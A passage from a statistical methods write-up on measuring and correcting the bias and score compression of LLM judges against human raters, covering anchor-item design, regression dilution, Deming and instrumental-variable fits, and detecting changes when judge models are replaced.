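Judge B in the running example has a slope of 0.6, which is similar to the slopes of these judges. Independent noise in the human scores cannot explain the result, because the yardstick already accounts for it. Errors that the two raters share could explain it only if they made up a third to more than half of the covariance between the raters. That seems like a lot, though raters with the same training may well share some errors.

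The average bias also grew with essay quality. When Rao and Callison-Burch grouped the essays by a separate overall score, Gemini's bias went from −0.59 levels in the lowest group to −1.09 in the highest, and Jev's went from −1.02 to −1.63 in its main setting. Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type as Jev, was much closer to the raters on average, but its bias doubled from −0.34 to −0.68. This evidence is weaker than the regression slopes, because the same trend would appear without any compression if a rater who overrated an essay overall also overrated its grammar.

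### When each item has only one human score

Lyu and Thompson plotted the average judge score at each worker rating from 1 to 9 for eight judges that scored responses one at a time. The judges' averages varied much less than the workers' ratings did. This could be compression or the effect of noise in the workers' ratings.

Nobody knows how reliable those ratings are, because each response has only one rating. The researchers say they cannot tell whether a disagreement comes from the worker, the judge or both. The ratings' reliability may well be low. Even after recalibration, the best judge's scores explained only 8.5 per cent of the variance in individual ratings, although poor judging could also be the reason.

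Comparing the spread of the scores does not show whether bias changes with score level either. The open model GPT-OSS had the smallest average bias, +0.12 points, and its scores had 0.83 times the standard deviation of the workers' ratings. Its scores bunched near the threshold, so it accepted 78.4 per cent of the responses, 17 percentage points more than the workers did. But random error widens the spread of the workers' ratings, so a judge with less random error would also have a narrower spread, even if it did not compress its scores.

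Llama 3.3 is an exception. It gave almost every response an 8 and ranked one response above the other in only 5.1 per cent of the pairs. Scores that hardly vary cannot be following the quality of the responses, however noisy the workers are, so the judge's slope must be close to zero.

The same problem affects a study of medical drawings. In the Clock Drawing Test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. A human scorer rates the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave several LLMs 597 drawings, about 100 with each human score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the drawings with a human score of 5. The other models' scores were also closer to the middle than the human scores. Psychologists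 call this effect central tendency in human raters.

Mistakes in the human scores would produce the same pattern, and taking equal numbers of drawings with each score does not prevent this. The 97 drawings with a score of 0 were the only zeros in the test portion, which was about a fifth of the more than 63,000 drawings. When a score is this rare, mistakenly giving a 0 to a few of the more common drawings that deserve a 1 can account for a large share of the zeros.

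Zhang and colleagues have a partial control, an image-recognition model that they trained on other drawings from the same source. Both models were compared with the same human scores of the 597 drawings, so the same scoring errors affect both. GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower than the trained model's (95 per cent interval 0.002 to 0.096), so most of any flattening in GPT-5's line is also present in the trained model's. Some of the trained model's flattening may arise because a model trained on noisy scores learns to predict values closer to the middle, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much GPT-5 compresses its scores.

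The experiments with the prompt are more informative because the drawings and their human scores stayed the same throughout. When the researchers added 30 example drawings with their scores, GPT-5 gave the correct score to 52 per cent of the drawings with a human score of 5, up from 22 per cent. At the bottom of the scale, the figure rose only from 35 to 41 per cent. When they instead removed the medical language from the prompt, the figure at the top fell to 5 per cent. Noise in the human scores cannot explain these changes, so at least part of the shortfall at the top came from the judge.

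Zhang and colleagues interpret the shortfall as reluctance to give extreme scores. They point out that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that humans scored 4, but to only 22 of those that humans scored 5. With about 100 drawings in each group, however, that difference is well within chance. The results fit at least as well with GPT-5 hardly distinguishing a 4 from a 5. The ELLIPSE judges did not avoid the bottom of their scale. Only one of the 1,548 human trait scores was at level 1, but the judges put between 30 and 376 there. "Compression" is therefore a safer word than "central tendency" for what these studies have in common, since a judge can understate differences without avoiding the ends of the scale.

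### Groups that do not depend on a human score

Researchers can avoid the false slope if they group items by something other than a human score. Random errors in the panel's scores then average out within each group, even with only one human score per item.

Asjad (2026) did this with computer code in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*. A decompiler turns a finished program back into source code, but the result is hard to read, with variable names such as "iVar1". Asjad had an LLM rewrite the code to make it clearer. An LLM judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) and a human volunteer who didn't know the study's hypotheses then rated both versions of 20 pieces of code for overall usefulness, from 1 to 5.

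| | Decompiler's version | Rewritten version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| LLM judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |
| Judge minus human | −1.70 | +0.50 | |

The judge's gap between the two versions is 2.8 times the human's. The judge was too harsh on the weaker version and slightly too lenient on the stronger one, which is the opposite of compression. It also exaggerated the gap on the three narrower questions, about names, structure and comments. The two graders mostly agreed on the order, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for overall usefulness.

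Random error in the human ratings is unlikely to explain the result, since Asjad grouped the code by version and the judge's gap was larger in 17 of the 20 pairs. The human rater could well have made a systematic error, because the volunteer had no experience of this kind of code and may not have seen how unhelpful the decompiler's version was. The two versions also differ in kind as well as in quality. The judge may penalise machine-made names, in which case it would not exaggerate the difference between good and bad ordinary code. With one rater and 20 pairs, the result shows that a judge can exaggerate a difference, but not how often judges do so.

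In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of human raters. Each judge model marked another model's answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own. The judges tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understate the accuracy of stronger ones.

Suppose, for example, that a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A perfect model scores only 80, because the judge marks it wrong on the 20 questions the judge itself got wrong. A weaker model answers 60 questions correctly, all of them among the judge's 80. It also gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the other 20, and the judge marks those 12 as correct, so the weaker model scores 60 + 12 = 72. The measured difference between the two models is 8 points, while the true difference is 40.

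The answer key doesn't have the random error that a panel's scores have, so Kim and colleagues' result cannot be regression to the mean. However, the result covers only the average accuracy of whole models, and the judge's only reference is its own answer to each question. A judge that grades essays against a written rubric may behave differently. The result suggests that compression is likely when a judge has to rely on its own knowledge to decide what is correct, as when it checks facts or mathematics without a reference answer.

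Large average biases are thus well established for LLM judges, and most are toward harshness. On some tasks, the bias also changes with score level. The best evidence for this comes from two of the four English essay sets and the ELLIPSE essays. The direction of this change varies, as the code ratings and probably the long narratives show. An analyst therefore can't take the slope from another study, or even assume it is below 1, and has to estimate it with anchor items from the task at hand.

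## Choosing anchor items and rescoring them

An analyst must first choose the items the human panel will score. Because it costs little to have an LLM judge score extra items, the simplest design is to have the panel and every judge score all the items in one anchor set.

### One set of anchors for every judge

If judges A and B score the same items, the panel's errors cancel when the analyst compares the two judges. With 100 shared items, the average difference between the judges has a standard error of 0.16. If each judge scored a different 100 items, the analyst could compare them by subtracting judge B's average paired difference from the panel from judge A's. The standard error would then be 0.22, even though the panel would have scored twice as many items.

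Satellite scientists call this indirect comparison a double difference, and they use it when two instruments never observe the same thing. In *SNPP and N20 VIIRS thermal emissive bands calibration comparison*, Chang and Xiong (2022) compared identical infrared instruments on two satellites that share an orbit but never pass over the same place at the same time. They compared each with a third instrument, on a satellite that images the same side of the Earth every ten minutes, and subtracted one difference from the other. The third instrument's readings differed noticeably from both because it covers slightly different wavelengths, but the subtraction cancelled most of this mismatch. The two identical instruments agreed to within 0.1 kelvin.

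A panel's bias cancels in the same way if the panel is equally lenient in both comparisons. The *Double-Difference Method*, a guide from GSICS, an international programme for calibrating weather satellites, also requires a stable reference. If the raters change between batches, the analyst needs another way to link the batches. *A Bayesian approach to the linking of key comparisons* (2015) describes how national measurement laboratories link regional comparison exercises to worldwide ones through laboratories that take part in both. An LLM judge could similarly link the batches by scoring both, as long as its version and prompt stay fixed.

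Random errors add up in an indirect comparison instead of cancelling. For two laboratories, the squared uncertainties add (*Degrees of Equivalence in a Key Comparison*, 2010). Thorlund and Mills (2012), in *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis*, calculate that an indirect comparison of two medical treatments needs 4,000 patients to be as precise as a direct comparison with 1,000. Each half of the indirect comparison has only half the patients, which doubles its variance, and adding the two variances doubles it again. The smaller half limits the precision, so by their formula, a judge with 30 anchor items and another with 300 can be compared about as precisely as if they shared 27.

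Comparing averages can also mislead when the bias changes with score level, because a judge's average difference then depends on which items it scored. When judges scored different items, an analyst should compare their bias curves as well as their averages.

For a long series of satellites, FIDUCEO's *Harmonisation* describes solving all the sensor-to-sensor and sensor-to-reference comparisons together as simultaneous equations. Analysts of LLM judges can usually avoid this because they can have every judge score the same items. In Sunkavalli's audit, every judge scored every Portuguese essay, and simple averages ranked the judges by severity in the same order as the fitted statistical models did. The whole audit cost about $460 in model calls.

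### Covering the range of levels

The anchor items should span the levels at which the analyst wants to know the bias. If the levels in the running example had variance 1 instead of 4, the standard error of judge B's slope with 100 items would rise from 0.06 to 0.15, and the analyst would need almost 600 items to bring it back to 0.06. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ran into this problem when they fitted a line to convert an old judge's scores of research proposals into its successor's. The old judge, a version of Google's Gemma model, had scored the anchors within a two-point range. The fitted slope was 2.5, and the conversion made the average error on other proposals many times larger.

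In the running example, a random sample of 50 items would include only about three above level 8 and three below level 2, so analysts may want to add items with extreme scores. Whether this distorts the results depends on which score they use to select items and which line they fit. The table shows the slopes for judge A with a very large number of items.

| Anchor items | Slope of judge's score on panel's | Slope of panel's score on judge's |
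|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Top half by panel's score | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Top half by judge's score | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Top and bottom fifths by panel's score | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Top and bottom fifths by judge's score | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Selecting anchor items by the score on the horizontal axis of the fit doesn't change the slope. Suppose the analyst fits the panel's score as a function of the judge's. Choosing more items that the judge scored 8 gives a better estimate of the panel's average score for those items but doesn't change the average itself. Choosing items that the panel scored highly raises that average, because it leaves out items that the judge scored highly and the panel didn't.

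This contradicts the warning in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) that oversampling one tail of the judge's scores biases the slope of a linear correction. Morandi's correction predicts the reference score from the judge's score, so it is the fit in the right-hand column. Selecting by the judge's score does not bias the slope of that fit if the true relationship is a straight line, but the warning is correct if the relationship is curved. One of Morandi's examples adds 0.4 tanh(0.9(j − 3)) to a straight line, where j is the judge's score from 1 to 5. This adds 0.36 to the slope in the middle of the scale but only 0.04 at either end, so a line fitted mostly to high scores would be too shallow for the middle. Morandi's experiments sampled the anchors at random, so they did not test the warning.

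Selecting items by the panel's score also causes a problem when the analyst corrects for the panel's noise. Judge A's slope on the panel's score stays at 0.80, and dividing it by the panel's reliability of 0.80 correctly gives 1. But if the analyst estimates reliability from only the top and bottom fifths, the estimate is 0.91, because those items' scores are unusually spread out. The corrected slope is then 0.88, which wrongly suggests that judge A compresses its scores. The analyst should estimate reliability from a random sample, or select items using a preliminary human rating and then discard that rating.

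The safest way to get extreme items is to draw them at random with unequal but known probabilities. An analyst can have the judge score every available item, sample high and low scores more heavily, and weight each chosen item by the inverse of its probability of selection. With these weights, either fit recovers the results of a random sample. The weights also help when there are several judges, since selecting by one judge's scores can distort the fits for the others. *Metric Match* (2026) describes a related approach from earlier research that oversamples the items expected to contribute most to the estimate's variance.

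*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers the simpler case where every answer is either correct or incorrect and the human label is taken as the truth. Lee and colleagues estimate how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it rejects incorrect ones. These rates don't depend on the mix of answers, so the analyst can choose the mix in the calibration set that gives the most precise accuracy estimate. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers, rejects 70 per cent of incorrect ones and accepts half of a large test set. The true accuracy is then one third, and their variance formula implies that the best calibration set has about three incorrect answers for every correct one. The analyst doesn't know the rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind.

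### More items or second ratings

If the panel's reliability is known, the standard error of judge B's slope is about 0.09 with 50 items and 0.06 with 100. With 50 items, the 95 per cent interval around a slope of 0.6 runs from 0.42 to 0.78, which is narrow enough to establish compression. An analyst would need about 400 items for an 80 per cent chance of detecting mild compression, such as a slope of 0.9.

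These figures assume two human ratings per item. With the same total number of ratings, the analyst can instead collect one rating per item on twice as many items. The table compares several ways to allocate 200 human ratings.

| Design | Standard error of judge B's slope, reliability known | Standard error, reliability estimated from the same ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one rating each | 0.053 | Impossible |
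| 150 items, 50 of them rated twice | 0.057 | 0.077 |
| 100 items, two ratings each | 0.063 | 0.070 |
| 67 items, three ratings each | 0.073 | 0.076 |
| 50 items, four ratings each | 0.081 | 0.083 |

Single ratings look best in the first column, but an analyst cannot estimate the reliability from them. Judge B's slope of 0.40 on a single rating would mean a true slope of 0.5 if the reliability were 0.8, and a true slope of 0.8 if the reliability were 0.5. More items would not narrow this range. Using a reliability from another study is risky too, because an analyst who assumed 0.75 instead of the correct 0.67 would get a slope of 0.53, an error larger than the standard error.

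If the panel's reliability has to be estimated from the same data, rating every item twice is the best of these designs. For an analyst who only wants the average bias, rating more items once is better, because random error in the panel doesn't distort an average. For judge A, rating 200 items once gives the average bias a standard error of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for rating 100 items twice.

Running the judge more times cannot replace human ratings. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, the judges' disagreements about particular essays that persisted across runs had a variance of 3,471, and differences between runs added 1,877. Averaging three runs would remove 23 per cent of the combined variance, and no number of runs could remove more than 35 per cent.

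The analyst may also need to hold some anchors back from fitting. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) divides the human labels into those used to find candidate judges, those used to fit each correction and those used to choose among the corrections. If the same items are used both to fit and to choose, the most flexible correction can look best because it fits their noise. An analyst who has settled on one judge and a straight-line correction can use nearly all the anchors for fitting.

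### Biases that more items cannot reveal

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examine judges that pick the better of two answers and may prefer elaborate ones. A common remedy is to add this preference to a statistical model and estimate it from the judge's choices. In such a model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 are

(θ₁ + cx₁) − (θ₂ + cx₂) + κ,

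where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is its preference for the answer shown first.

Suppose that every elaborate answer is half a point better than the model assumed, and that the judge's preference for elaborate answers, c, is half a point smaller. Every sum θ + cx stays the same, so the model predicts exactly the same choices. We can therefore use the data to estimate how good each answer looks to the judge, but not how much of that is due to quality. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. They moved c by up to one point in either direction and refitted the qualities each time, and every value of c fitted the data equally well. Making 26 times as many comparisons did not help separate quality from preference. The model can give a single estimate of c only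 because of its prior assumptions.

Xu and colleagues solved the problem by writing each answer in a terse and an elaborate version with the same factual content, and the model gave both versions the same quality. When the judge compares the two versions, quality cancels and only c and κ remain. With just eight pairs of versions, the best-fitting value of c made the data about 49,000 times as probable as the worst-fitting value within one point of it.

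Human scores on the anchor items also help, because they measure quality independently of the judge. But they may not be enough if the panel shares the judge's preference, or if most of the strong anchors are elaborate and most of the weak ones are terse. In the second case, a judge that rewards elaboration will seem to exaggerate the difference between weak and strong work. Asjad's comparison of decompiled and rewritten code was ambiguous in this way, and more pairs of the same kind would not have resolved it. Scoring terse and elaborate versions of both weak and strong items would separate a preference for elaboration from a slope above 1.

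However, the two versions must actually be equally good. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, people tended to score longer summaries higher. When Xu and colleagues removed the judge's apparent preference for length, the ranking found 43 per cent of the best summaries, down from 52 per cent. They therefore recommend turning on such a correction only if it does not reduce agreement with a few trusted comparisons. With ten or more of these, the check never turned on a harmful correction in their trials, but it turned on helpful ones only 34 per cent of the time with ten comparisons and 59 per cent with 40.

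### When the judge changes

A bias estimate applies to one version of a judge, and providers often replace versions. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions on the Portuguese essays, which are scored on a 1,000-point scale.

| Old version → new version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
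| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Their direction was unpredictable even within one family, since Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher. If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' scores would fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. Estimating each version's bias on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline, leaving an error of at most 13 points in 95 per cent of simulated deployments.

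Detecting a change takes fewer essays than correcting it and requires no new human scores. The analyst gives the same essays to both versions of the judge and tests whether the average change in score is zero. This compares each essay with itself, so differences in quality between essays cancel. The changes for individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so an average over 20 essays has a standard error of roughly 11 to 23 points. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's monitor had at least an 86 per cent chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

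A test of the average score can miss a change in slope. If a provider replaced judge A with judge B, scores would rise by 1.7 points at level 2 and fall by 0.7 at level 8. Anchor items with a mean level of 6.25 would show no average change.

Zhang and Yang compared Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 on 220 research proposals and found that the change in scoring depended on how human reviewers had rated the proposals. On average, Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter, which is consistent with no change. But it was 0.80 stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because the reviewers' scores were used only to sort the proposals, not to calculate the difference between the two versions. Gemma 4 spreads weak and strong proposals further apart, so adding a constant to its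 scores would not restore Gemma 3's. An analyst should therefore plot the change in each anchor's score against its panel score, because plotting it against either version's score would produce a false slope from regression to the mean.

The choice of anchors also affects the estimated bias. Half of Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors were proposals chosen for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the 48 anchors, nearly three times the figure for the larger set.

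Some changes in a judge's scoring cannot be corrected. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2, the new version gave 93 per cent of 300 proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific justification for each. They suggest checking first whether the scores still distinguish good proposals from bad ones, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, and then whether adding a constant would correct the scores. Together, these checks take about 200 judge calls.

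When a provider changes a judge model without notice, an analyst who sees scores move can't tell whether the judge or the work being scored has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations by regularly rescoring a fixed set of human-labeled anchors. Because the anchors never change, a systematic shift in their scores must come from the judge.

In Li's simulations with real scores of AI responses, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.5 Flash changed the average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 50 anchors and rescoring one for every 20 new items revealed the change in only 4 of 60 runs, while using 200 anchors and rescoring one for every 5 new items revealed it in all 60. The second design also did four times as much rescoring per new item, so the improvement can't be attributed to the larger set alone.

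Checking a judge frequently for changes requires a statistical test designed for repeated use. A standard test at the 5 per cent level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the runs where nothing had changed. Li instead used a test that works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The balance starts at 1 and, if the judge has not changed, has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10, however often the analyst looks. With thresholds set this way, the test raised false alarms in 3 per cent of runs.

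Fixed anchors cannot show how the judge handles new kinds of work. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that sends about 300 new items a week to human raters, with extra weight on recently added titles. The company samples fixed proportions of the items that the judge accepted, sent for revision or rejected, so that weeks are comparable. These samples can reveal problems with new material, but they need new human ratings every week. Fixed anchors need human ratings only once, unless the panel's standard changes.

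## Fitting a straight-line bias when both graders err

Estimating judge B's slope from the anchor items by ordinary least-squares regression makes its scoring look more compressed than it is. With the panel's mean score on the horizontal axis, this method fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the judge's scores. The line's slope is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the variance of the panel's, which for judge B is 2.4/5 = 0.48, while the true slope is 0.60.

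Ordinary regression treats the horizontal values as exact, but the panel's scores contain error, which flattens the fitted line. *The Same Problem by Different Names* (2026) shows that this flattening, which statisticians call regression dilution, is the same problem as regression to the mean. Noise in the vertical values makes the slope less certain without systematically tilting the line, as Vera-Valdés and Grivas (2024) show in *Robust estimation of carbon dioxide airborne fraction under measurement errors* for a regression of atmospheric carbon dioxide on emissions.

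The fitted line still passes through the two averages, 5 for the panel and 4.5 for judge B, so it gives the correct average bias of −0.5. The error appears at scores above or below the panel's average.

### Dividing by the panel's reliability

Noise in the panel's scores shrinks the slope by a factor equal to the panel's reliability, so the simplest repair is to divide by it:

slope = 0.48/0.80 = 0.60

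offset = judge's mean − slope × panel's mean = 4.5 − 0.60 × 5 = 1.5

If the two raters' errors are independent, the covariance of their separate scores estimates the variance of the levels, which is 4. Dividing this by the variance of the panel's mean score, 5, gives a reliability of 0.80.

An analyst with only one human score per item can try a range of values for the panel's reliability. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/errsvars* passes on a suggestion to use 1, 0.75 and 0.65, which would give judge B slopes of 0.48, 0.64 and 0.74. It can be more informative to work out what reliability would mean judge B had no compression. That value is 0.48, and an analyst may be able to rule it out without knowing the exact reliability.

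### Deming regression

Deming regression allows for error in both sets of scores. Hawkins and Kraker (2025), in *Precision Profile Weighted Deming Regression for Methods Comparison*, describe it for medical laboratories that compare a new test with an accepted one. Deming regression estimates the line and every item's level together, allowing each grader's scores to deviate from the fitted values in proportion to that grader's error.

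The analyst must supply δ, the judge's error variance divided by the panel's. If v(J) and v(P) are the variances of the judge's and the panel's scores and c is their covariance, then

slope = [v(J) − δv(P) + √((v(J) − δv(P))² + 4δc²)] / 2c

For judge B, v(J) is 2.44, v(P) is 5 and c is 2.4. The correct ratio is 1, so the formula gives a slope of (−2.56 + 5.44)/4.8 = 0.60. The offset follows from the averages as before. Assuming a different ratio would give quite different estimates of the judge's bias.

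| Assumed ratio of error variances | Slope | Bias at level 2 | Bias at level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (judge has no error) | 1.02 | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | +0.08 | −1.08 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.60 | +0.70 | −1.70 |
| 4 | 0.51 | +0.97 | −1.97 |
| Infinite (panel has no error) | 0.48 | +1.06 | −2.06 |

All five lines come from the same variances and covariance, so the scores alone give no reason to prefer one. *Pairwise Agreement Among Field-Based Body-Fat Estimation Methods in Physically Active Adults* (2026) had no repeated measurements from which to estimate the ratio, so it ran the regression for ratios from 0.25 to 4 and treated the results only as a sensitivity check.

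How much the assumed ratio of error variances matters depends on the correlation between the graders, because the lowest slope in such a table is the highest one multiplied by the squared correlation. In one of Hawkins and Kraker's examples, two vitamin D tests correlated at 0.95, and changing the assumed ratio from 1 to 25 moved the slope only from 1.086 to 1.096. A rough guess at the ratio is good enough for a laboratory in that position, but it is close to useless for Judge B, which correlates with the panel at 0.69.

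*Geometric View of Measurement Errors* (2010) discusses dividing the two standard deviations, which avoids having to choose a ratio. For judge B this gives √(2.44/5) = 0.70. The method is correct only if the judge and the panel are equally reliable, and that assumption is no easier to defend than a choice of ratio.

### Why repeated calls do not supply the ratio

Running the judge many times on each item measures only the part of its error that varies between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 50 runs on each of 29 questions with two GPT models as judges. Differences between runs on the same question made up 44.7 per cent of the variance in scores. The paper attributes the other 55.3 per cent to real differences in quality, but that share also includes every error the judge repeats from run to run.

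Suppose that three-quarters of judge B's error variance comes from errors it repeats on every run. Reruns would then show a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, so the analyst would use a ratio of 0.25 and get a slope of 0.81. If reruns showed 35 per cent of the error variance, as in Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, the slope would be 0.75. Even that share may be an overestimate, since an error common to all 12 judges would not show up as disagreement between them.

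Sunkavalli also found that much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, one judge returned the same scores every time. Taken at face value, reruns of such a judge imply no error, and judge B's compression would disappear.

Statisticians call the repeated part equation error, the amount by which an item would miss the line even if both instruments had no noise. Carroll and Ruppert (1996), in *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models*, argue that analysts who ignore it typically overcorrect for measurement error and get too steep a slope. (Orthogonal regression is Deming regression with a ratio of 1.) Satellite scientists meet a similar problem when two sensors view slightly different scenes, and FIDUCEO includes both matching and instrument errors when it refits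 a sensor's calibration.

Hawkins and Kraker recommend a check that can catch the mistake. The analyst divides each item's distance from the line by the standard deviation that the assumed errors imply, and the results should have a standard deviation of 1. In the vitamin D comparison, their standard deviation was 2.52, although the error estimates came from dedicated precision studies. For judge B with an assumed error variance of 0.25, it would be 1.42, which 100 anchor items are enough to distinguish from 1. The check shows that the assumed errors are too small, but not which grader's. If both graders' assumed errors were too small by the same factor, the ratio and the slope would still be right.

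With two human ratings per item, the analyst doesn't need the ratio of error variances. The raters' covariance gives the variance of the levels, which is then used to find the slope. Subtracting the variance due to the levels from the judge's total variance leaves the judge's full error variance: 2.44 − 0.60² × 4 = 1.00. Deming regression is therefore most useful when each item has a single human score and the analyst has good outside evidence about both graders' errors. It also extends to errors that grow with the level, and *Multiple Instrument Methods Comparison by Precision-weighted Deming Regression* (Hawkins and Kraker, 2026) fits several instruments at once.

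### Using one rater to correct for the other

The split panel gives the slope directly, as a ratio of two covariances:

slope = cov(judge, rater 1) / cov(rater 2, rater 1) = 2.4/4 = 0.60

Rater 1's errors are unrelated to the judge's and rater 2's scores, so they drop out of both covariances. The variance of the levels cancels in the ratio, (0.6 × 4) / 4 = 0.6, which can be estimated without knowing any error variance.

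Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. Rater 1's score is the instrument, a quantity related to the other two scores only through the level. Vera-Valdés and Grivas use the method to estimate the share of emitted carbon dioxide that stays in the atmosphere. Research groups publish competing estimates of emissions from land-use change, and one group's series can serve as the instrument for another's. Vera-Valdés and Grivas prefer this method to Deming regression because it doesn't require a variance ratio or normally distributed errors. The correction made little difference in their data, and both methods put the share at about 44.8 per cent in the simpler model. Human grades are much noisier, and the correction changes judge B's slope by a quarter.

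Swapping the raters' roles gives a second ratio. The average of the two ratios is the judge's covariance with the panel mean divided by the raters' covariance with each other. This is identical to the reliability correction when the analyst estimates reliability from the same two raters, so agreement between the two methods is not evidence for either. Software may use only one order of the raters. The manual for *mecor* (2021), a package for correcting measurement error, notes that the result of its standard correction depends on which measurement the user names as the main one.

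The two ratios can differ by more than chance because each measures the judge against one rater's use of the scale (rater 2's in the formula above). If rater 1 had a slope of 0.75 and rater 2 a slope of 1.25, the ratios would be 0.48 and 0.80. Their harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) recovers the judge's slope on the panel's scale, 0.60, whereas their plain average is 0.64. A gap too large to be chance is worth reporting, because it means the raters disagree about how far apart weak and strong work should be.

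Like the split-panel check, the ratio assumes that the two raters' errors are independent. A covariance of 0.5 between those errors would lower judge B's slope to 2.4/4.5 = 0.53. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) warns that a wrongly chosen instrument can cause a large bias even when the original bias was small. The ratio also becomes erratic when the raters barely agree, because its denominator is then close to zero. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) concludes that the usual intervals work well for measurement error if reliability is reasonably high.

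### Putting an interval on the bias

An interval around the offset tells an analyst little if no real items are near level zero, so it is better to report the bias at levels that matter. With 100 anchor items, each scored by both raters, judge B's slope has a standard error of 0.07, and the estimated bias has these intervals:

| Level | Bias | Standard error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
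| 0 (the offset) | +1.5 | 0.37 | +0.8 to +2.2 |
| 2 | +0.7 | 0.24 | +0.2 to +1.2 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.12 | −0.7 to −0.3 |
| 8 | −1.7 | 0.24 | −2.2 to −1.2 |

The analyst can get such intervals from a bootstrap, which draws 100 items at random from the 100 anchors, with repeats allowed, and recomputes everything, including the reliability. All the scores for an item must stay together. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Vera-Valdés and Grivas instead resample the distances from the line and keep the horizontal values as observed. For judge B with a ratio of 1, data sets made that way would contain no panel error, and the repeated estimates would centre on about 0.74 instead of 0.60. Vera-Valdés and Grivas use only the spread of those estimates, but it is the spread for data without panel error.

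Hawkins and Kraker use the jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time. Neither procedure accounts for a wrong variance ratio or for shared errors, so an interval can be narrow but centered on the wrong slope. The error in the fitted line also carries over to every score the analyst corrects with it. Jensen and Ramirez, in *Anomalies in the Analysis of Calibrated Data*, prove that averaging more corrected readings does not remove this error.

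### Pooling several rubrics

Companies often run one judge on many rubrics, such as accuracy, tone and completeness, with only a handful of anchors for each. Morandi proposes a hierarchical model for this case. Each rubric r has its own straight line,

human score = α(r) + β(r) × judge's score + error,

and the model treats the rubrics' intercepts and slopes as draws from two normal distributions, whose means and spreads it estimates from all the rubrics together. A rubric with few anchors then borrows from the others.

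The pooled slope for a rubric is roughly a weighted average of the rubric's own estimate and the average slope of the other rubrics. If the rubric's own estimate has standard error s and the true slopes vary between rubrics with standard deviation τ, that estimate gets weight τ²/(τ² + s²). With judge B's noise, five anchors give a standard error of about 0.5. Suppose τ is 0.2, the other rubrics average 1.0, and the new rubric's five anchors give an estimate of 0.4. The weight is then 0.13 and the pooled slope is 0.92. If 100 anchors gave the same estimate, the weight would be 0.79 and the pooled slope 0.53.

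This works well if the judge behaves similarly across rubrics. It works badly for a rubric that differs from the rest, because the model pulls its estimate towards the others until it has enough anchors. In Sunkavalli's English essays, for example, the judges compressed the scale on two sets and stretched it on a third. With three or four rubrics, the data also contain very little information about τ. Morandi tested the model on a single rubric with an artificial judge, so the benefit of pooling across rubrics for LLM judges is still a reasonable expectation based on other fields.

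β is the slope of a regression that predicts the human score from the judge's score, and it equals the judge's reliability divided by the judge's own slope. Morandi is therefore wrong to read β as a measure of compression, with values well below 1 meaning that the judge squeezes scores towards the middle.

| | Judge's own slope | Judge's reliability | Slope of human score on judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
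| Judge A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judge B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

Morandi's interpretation implies that judge A compresses its scores and judge B is almost perfect, which is the wrong way round. Judge B's compression pushes the slope up, noise pulls it down, and the two effects happen to cancel. The problem doesn't show in Morandi's own experiment, but only by coincidence. The artificial judge's formula includes 0.85 times the reference score, which seems to match the fitted β of 0.84 to 0.86. But the formula also has a curved term that rises with the reference score, which makes the judge's overall slope on the reference steeper. Given the correlation of 0.896, that slope must have been about 0.95.

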